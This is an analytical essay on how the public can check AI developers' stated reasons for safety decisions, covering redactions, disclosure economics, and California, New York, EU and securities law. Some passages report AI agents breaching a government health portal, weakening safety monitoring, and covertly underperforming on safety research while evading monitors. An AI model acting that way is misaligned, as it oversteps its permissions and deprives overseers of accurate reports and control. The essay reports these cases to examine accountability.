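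Anthropic told METR that the redactions in METR's report on the company's AI research and development were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland operations, gave both reasons in a letter of 4 December to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report, and conceded that this made METR's work hard to verify.

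OpenAI gave nearly the same two reasons, safety and competition, for withholding details about GPT-4, but they are even harder to separate in Anthropic's case. If a competitor learned how Anthropic had sped up its research, the race between developers might become more dangerous, and Anthropic would also lose part of its lead. A company concerned only with safety would therefore redact many of the same paragraphs as one concerned only with keeping its lead.

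The committee's request is a slightly better test, because MPs don't build AI models. Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the material, so it could in principle have let a few people from Parliament read it in confidence. Its refusal suggests that it worried about any further copies, which is understandable for information this valuable. We can't tell from the refusal whether Anthropic was concerned about the information's value to its shareholders or to public safety, and White may well have given both reasons because both were true.

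Anthropic has not always used its power over METR's text this way. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. However, they had relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise notes that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it marks.

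The arrangement for METR's tests of the model Mythos 5.1 was looser. METR (2026) drafted a summary for Anthropic to publish, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, but readers cannot tell whether Anthropic changed anything, whereas a visible redaction would show them that something had been removed.

### A threshold met by expectation

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, the company meets its threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November, as Cotra reported, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its assessment the same week, and Cotra concluded from it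 that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The threshold applies whether Anthropic has observed a doubling or only expects one, but the difference matters a lot for the company's account of its own past. If it had observed a doubling, people would ask when, and whether it should have said so in August. An expectation can begin on the day the company announces it, which gave Anthropic a reason to prefer that route. This is only a possible motive, and nobody has published any discussion of the wording.

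The wording also has a respectable technical justification. METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, compared with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI began to help much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Someone could therefore agree with METR that progress on well-specified tasks had doubled and still deny having observed what the policy describes. Anthropic may have reasoned this way, but outsiders can't check because most of the evidence of how close it was to the threshold is redacted.

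A securities filing deserves somewhat more trust than a blog post, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties. But the incentives were mixed, since faster research would worry regulators and might well attract prospective investors.

### Incidents at OpenAI

Companies usually choose when to announce a new model, but they don't choose when an accident happens, so the delay before they disclose one is evidence about their reasons for reporting it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on computers independently, breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident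 "completely unacceptable".

No internal record of the delay is public, and the important unknown is when anyone at OpenAI first realised what the agent had done. If nobody noticed until September, the company failed to monitor its agent but told the government promptly. If staff knew in June, either someone decided to wait or nobody took responsibility for calling Canberra, and the company would owe an explanation. A dated internal message could show which of these happened.

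OpenAI's other disclosures suggest that it may be slow to publish in general. By mid-October it had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. A delay of months therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI was hiding a particular case. But the owner of a breached system can't wait for a careful report as the public can, because it may need to fix the vulnerability and warn the people whose data it holds.

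Later that month, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, but told ABC News that it had no satisfying explanation. That admission has some value because OpenAI could have published only the harmless interpretation, and few outsiders could have contradicted it.

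OpenAI went further in November 2026 with *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. The paper is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies publish only what flatters them, because it concerned a product OpenAI was selling, exposed a weakness in the monitoring the company relies on to catch such problems, and gave critics a reason to doubt safety research done with the model's help. OpenAI argued that an open refusal would have been right for many of the tasks, which makes the model look a little better, but it conceded that it had not found the exact cause.

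In its August report, Anthropic understated how close it was to one threshold but volunteered a serious lapse elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software that screens for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It then raised its estimate of the past risk.

Such admissions make a company's other statements more credible, but readers can't tell from them how many problems the company left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing much that it didn't have to, and thought better of the company for it, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

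## Making AI companies' explanations checkable

Readers have to assume less when others can check more of a company's account. Suppose a developer announces, "We delayed the model because tests showed a risk." That statement contains four claims, and each needs a different kind of check.

| What the sentence claims | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The tests found something, such as an ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus | An outside tester | The model, the test questions and the original logs |
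| Releasing the model would probably have led to harm | Experts can judge the reasoning, but only events can settle it | The company's analysis of the threat, and time |
| The finding weighed in the decision | A director, an investigator or a judge | The internal record and the people who decided |
| Without the finding, the company would have released the model on time | Someone who knows what else stood in the way | The original schedule, chip deliveries and decisions about similar models |

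Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The tests may have found what the company says they found, while a shortage of chips caused the delay. Or the leaders may have sincerely acted on a test that a contractor ran incorrectly. An outside tester who repeats the test can confirm only the first claim, though quoting her in a press release will make the company's whole explanation seem more credible.

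A forecast that a model would cause harm is hard to check if the developer delays the model, because no one can see whether the harm would have followed. Outsiders can still score a developer that makes many forecasts if it gives each a probability rather than writing only "a risk", which would fit any outcome.

Executives can testify about what worried them, but their testimony is poor evidence of what they would have done if the tests had gone well. A release schedule written before the tests is better evidence of that than anyone's memory.

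### Statements that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed speaker can convey to a listener who can't check the speaker's claims and knows the speaker's goals differ from their own. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk" because the speaker faces no penalty for lying.

Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The developer knows the figure and the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, while the developer wants them ten points lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model's danger was 60 would report 50. Once the regulator learned to add ten, the developer would start subtracting twenty, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

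Rough statements about risk can still be credible. Suppose the regulator takes "low" to mean 0 to 70 and "high" to mean 70 to 100, and sets restrictions at the midpoint of that range, 35 or 85. A developer whose risk is exactly 70 prefers restrictions of 60. Both 35 and 85 are 25 points away from that, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. A developer below 70 does better by saying "low", and one above 70 does better by saying "high". Neither has a reason to lie, so the regulator learns which range the risk is in.

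The further apart their interests are, the fewer grades of danger the developer can convey.

| How much lower the developer wants restrictions | Most grades it can credibly convey |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the regulator learns nothing |

Readers can therefore get at most a coarse grade from test results that nobody can check. Stated motives are even less informative, because every developer wants the public to believe it acted for safety, whether or not it did. A developer that delayed a model for safety and one that delayed it because it ran short of chips will issue the same statement, so readers can't use the statement to tell them apart. Readers learn more when a company gives a reason that makes it look worse, as Sutskever did when he ranked competition above safety in explaining OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4.

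The model describes one conversation between strangers, and it leaves out conscience. Real executives speak repeatedly, many dislike lying, and a lawsuit may expose a lie years later. These factors make their statements more informative than the table suggests, but fear of exposure encourages honesty only if the truth sometimes comes out.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper with a much more hopeful result for claims that the audience *can* check. In their models, a company can publish its information or withhold it, but can't falsify it.

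Suppose 100 developers have all run the same safety test, with 20 at each score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). At first the public assumes that a silent developer is average, a 3. Those with a 4 or 5 gain by publishing, so they do. The silent ones now have scores of 1 to 3 and an average of 2, so the developers with a 3 publish too. The average of the rest is then 1.5, so the developers with a 2 also publish. Every developer that scored above 1 has now published without a law requiring it, and the public can tell that any silent developer scored 1.

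The result depends on the public knowing that each developer has a score. Suppose only 50 of the 100 ran the test, ten at each score, and outsiders can't tell which. Developers that scored 1 or 2 can then hide among the 50 that never tested. If the public assumes the untested models are average, the 70 silent developers average about 2.6. A developer with a 3 still publishes, but one with a 2 is better off keeping quiet. A rule requiring developers to announce every test they ran, with its date, would prevent this even if the results stayed private.

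If a company might be withholding a passage to protect trade secrets or security, readers can't assume that the passage is damaging. They can therefore learn little about the hidden text from Anthropic's redactions in METR's report.

The disclosure models don't help much with motives, because nobody can certify a motive. A company can publish emails, but readers don't know what other emails exist, so a selection that leaves out the damning ones may look the same as a complete and innocent record. A company's silence about its reasons isn't suspicious, since many companies stay silent and the Supreme Court's Macquarie decision makes silence safer with investors. A board could number and date every paper that the decision-makers saw, so that an investigator would know whether anything was missing.

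### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI mostly deal with test results and precautions, and seldom with reasons.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding. Companies may follow the code to comply with it. | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
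| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Proposals in Congress | Undecided |

California's SB 53 comes closest to regulating companies' explanations. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish "a justification for that modification" within 30 days, but the law doesn't require this to be their actual reason for the change.

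It also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how the company manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a careless statement can break the law even if the speaker believed it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers added this exception while amending the bill. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

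If the invented developer had made up its test results, it would clearly have broken this rule, provided the risk was catastrophic as the law defines it: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes a model commits on its own, or loss of control. The case is less clear if the results were real and the chips had caused the delay. The state could argue that the developer had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the developer could answer that its statements about the risk were all true. The law doesn't mention motives. It also wouldn't cover an excuse like TikTok's for its time limit, because screen time is not a catastrophic risk.

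The law lets companies redact the documents it makes them publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so a court could later compare the two versions. But a company may cite several of these grounds for the same redaction, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

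### Incident reports that the public can't read

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These deadlines would show whether a company reported late, but they run from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report an incident after it happens.

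The definition of an incident is also narrow. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law, three of the four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe to have occurred. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that disabled its monitoring and then denied it might meet that test.

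The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Secrecy may encourage fuller reports, but it also means that only officials can compare what a company told the state with what it told the public.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, their report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they concede that California still needs to strengthen those checks. Lawmakers removed one obvious check, the independent audit. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether they had followed their own safety plans.

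### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law's most useful addition may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make its own rules, so it could in principle ask for better evidence without a new law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois has passed a similar bill.

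The EU asks for reasons more directly in its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes how it took the decision, and states the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Stating those conditions is unusually valuable because officials can later check the company against them.

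Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026, including for giving it misleading information. It can also demand documents and test models itself. However, the public sees at most a summary of the report. Companies must file the report when they release a model, so a company that withholds a model generally has nothing to file. Announcements about withheld models therefore get the least official scrutiny, even though outsiders have the least information for checking them.

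### Auditors and evaluators

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had told the Senate that voluntary commitments go "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

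*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use or release them.

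*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, quotes one of the bill's sponsors as saying that it would ensure that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise". That is a fair description for test results, because an evaluator who ran the tests herself wouldn't need the company's account of them. She might also learn something about the company's motives. If she knew in May that the tests had gone well and that the chips were late, the company would find it hard to claim in June that the tests had delayed the launch. But the bill's purpose is to test models, and executives could still discuss the launch date without her, so she might not learn their reasons for choosing it.

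Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Testers also need enough staff. Commenting on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that if a developer may release its model when government evaluators miss a deadline, the check's strength depends on the agency's capacity. It added that because there are about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

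### Employees who know the reason

The people best able to contradict a company's false explanation usually work there. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and most of the dangers that worried him were not illegal.

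SB 53 partly fills that gap. It bars developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, including its ban on false statements. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A salesman who heard the chief executive admit that the safety delay was really about chips would not qualify. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

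When a company is accused of retaliation, outsiders again have to judge whether its stated reasons are the real ones. Sayidali and her co-authors describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. A court could compare how the company treated other people accused of similar conduct, as courts do in pretext cases, but that takes years, and her former colleagues have to decide now whether to speak up.

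### Lying to investors about reasons

Securities law has dealt with false reasons since before AI law existed. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank holding company wanted to buy out the minority shareholders of a Virginia bank for $42 a share. The bank's directors told these shareholders that they had approved the plan because it offered a "high" value. Doris Sandberg sued, claiming that the directors didn't believe this and had approved the plan to keep their seats. A jury valued her shares at $60 each.

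The Supreme Court held that a statement of reasons can be a false statement of fact. When directors give a reason, they assert both that they acted for it and that what it describes is true. Here they had said the price was high, which evidence about the bank's assets and prospects could disprove. But a plaintiff must show that the statement was false or misleading about its subject, not just that the directors had a hidden motive, because the Court did not want lawsuits based only on a director's "unclean heart". Sandberg lost for a different reason. The buyer already controlled enough votes to approve the deal without the minority.

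If the invented developer were a listed company that told shareholders it had delayed its model for safety, and the risk was real, its hidden motive alone would probably not make it liable. But its explanation would also have falsely implied that it had enough chips, which matters a great deal to investors. Securities law is most effective when a false reason conceals a business problem.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about what it knew or how it formed the view. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had stated when it sold shares that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court's example of a misleading opinion was a company that says it believes its conduct is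 lawful when it has never consulted a lawyer. Similarly, an AI developer that writes "we believe our model is safe" in a share offering implies that it has done a reasonable amount of testing.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Buyers can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. This rule covers the statement in Anthropic's amended S-1 that it had met its research threshold on the basis of expectation, not observation. Nothing public shows that this statement was false. If internal data contradicted it, the *Omnicare* test would apply well, because the statement describes the basis for the company's view.

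Investors would still have to show that the difference mattered to them, and they can't recover damages unless they lost money. A company is therefore unlikely to pay damages for a misleading safety explanation while its shares are doing well.

American law protects many of a listed company's forecasts if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's forecasts in its offering documents therefore carry more legal risk than those it will make next year.

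Other effects will last. Anthropic must now file regular reports that its chief executive and finance chief certify, and federal law protects its employees if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. If the share price drops after a safety failure, investors will probably sue, and discovery may follow. Private companies can also commit securities fraud, but a listed one has far more shareholders who might complain. Google and Meta have been subject to these rules for years, and Meta's record suggests that the rules don't prevent misleading statements, though they may help to expose them.

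All of this protects investors. A false safety reason that pleased shareholders and harmed only the public would give them nothing to sue over.

### Three ways to use a stated reason

One response is to ignore what companies say about their motives and check what they do. The cheap-talk model supports this, since a stated motive that nobody can verify carries almost no information. It works well for precautions that outsiders can test, such as whether a model refuses to help with a weapon. But conduct needs interpreting too. In October 2026, after Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill read like "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". That may be right, but a company might also propose a weak bill because it thinks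 a stronger one can't pass. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft, which fits either explanation.

Others treat motives as evidence of what a company will do next. This requires evidence of the motive, and motives change when money runs short or a new chief executive arrives. Outsiders can partly avoid this problem by asking the company to turn its motive into a prediction. The invented developer could have written: "We had planned to release the model on 1 June. In May it passed our virus test, and an outside laboratory got the same result. We will release it once our safeguards block 99% of such requests. We are also short of chips until August."

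Readers could check nearly all of that. If the safeguards reach 99% in October and the company releases the model then, the safety reason looks real. If it releases the model in August with the safeguards at 90%, the chips mattered more. If both happen in the same month, readers learn little. The company can claim that circumstances have changed, but it would have to explain why in public, and SB 53 already requires something similar when a large developer rewrites its framework.

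Few companies will volunteer the sentence about the chips if critics treat it as a confession. A third view is therefore that courts and critics should avoid punishing candour so heavily that companies stop keeping records. This is a real danger, since some lawyers already advise companies on what not to write down. But the argument can also be convenient for companies, and taken far enough it would mean protecting a memo that proves a company lied.

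In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't extend to crimes. An AI regulator could adopt a similar compromise by treating a written admission of a commercial motive as no offence, while heavily penalising a company for making a false statement or destroying the record. SB 53's good-faith exception is a small step in this direction. The law's five-year record-keeping rule covers only the passages a company redacts from documents it has to publish, so a developer can comply without keeping any messages about why it delayed a model.
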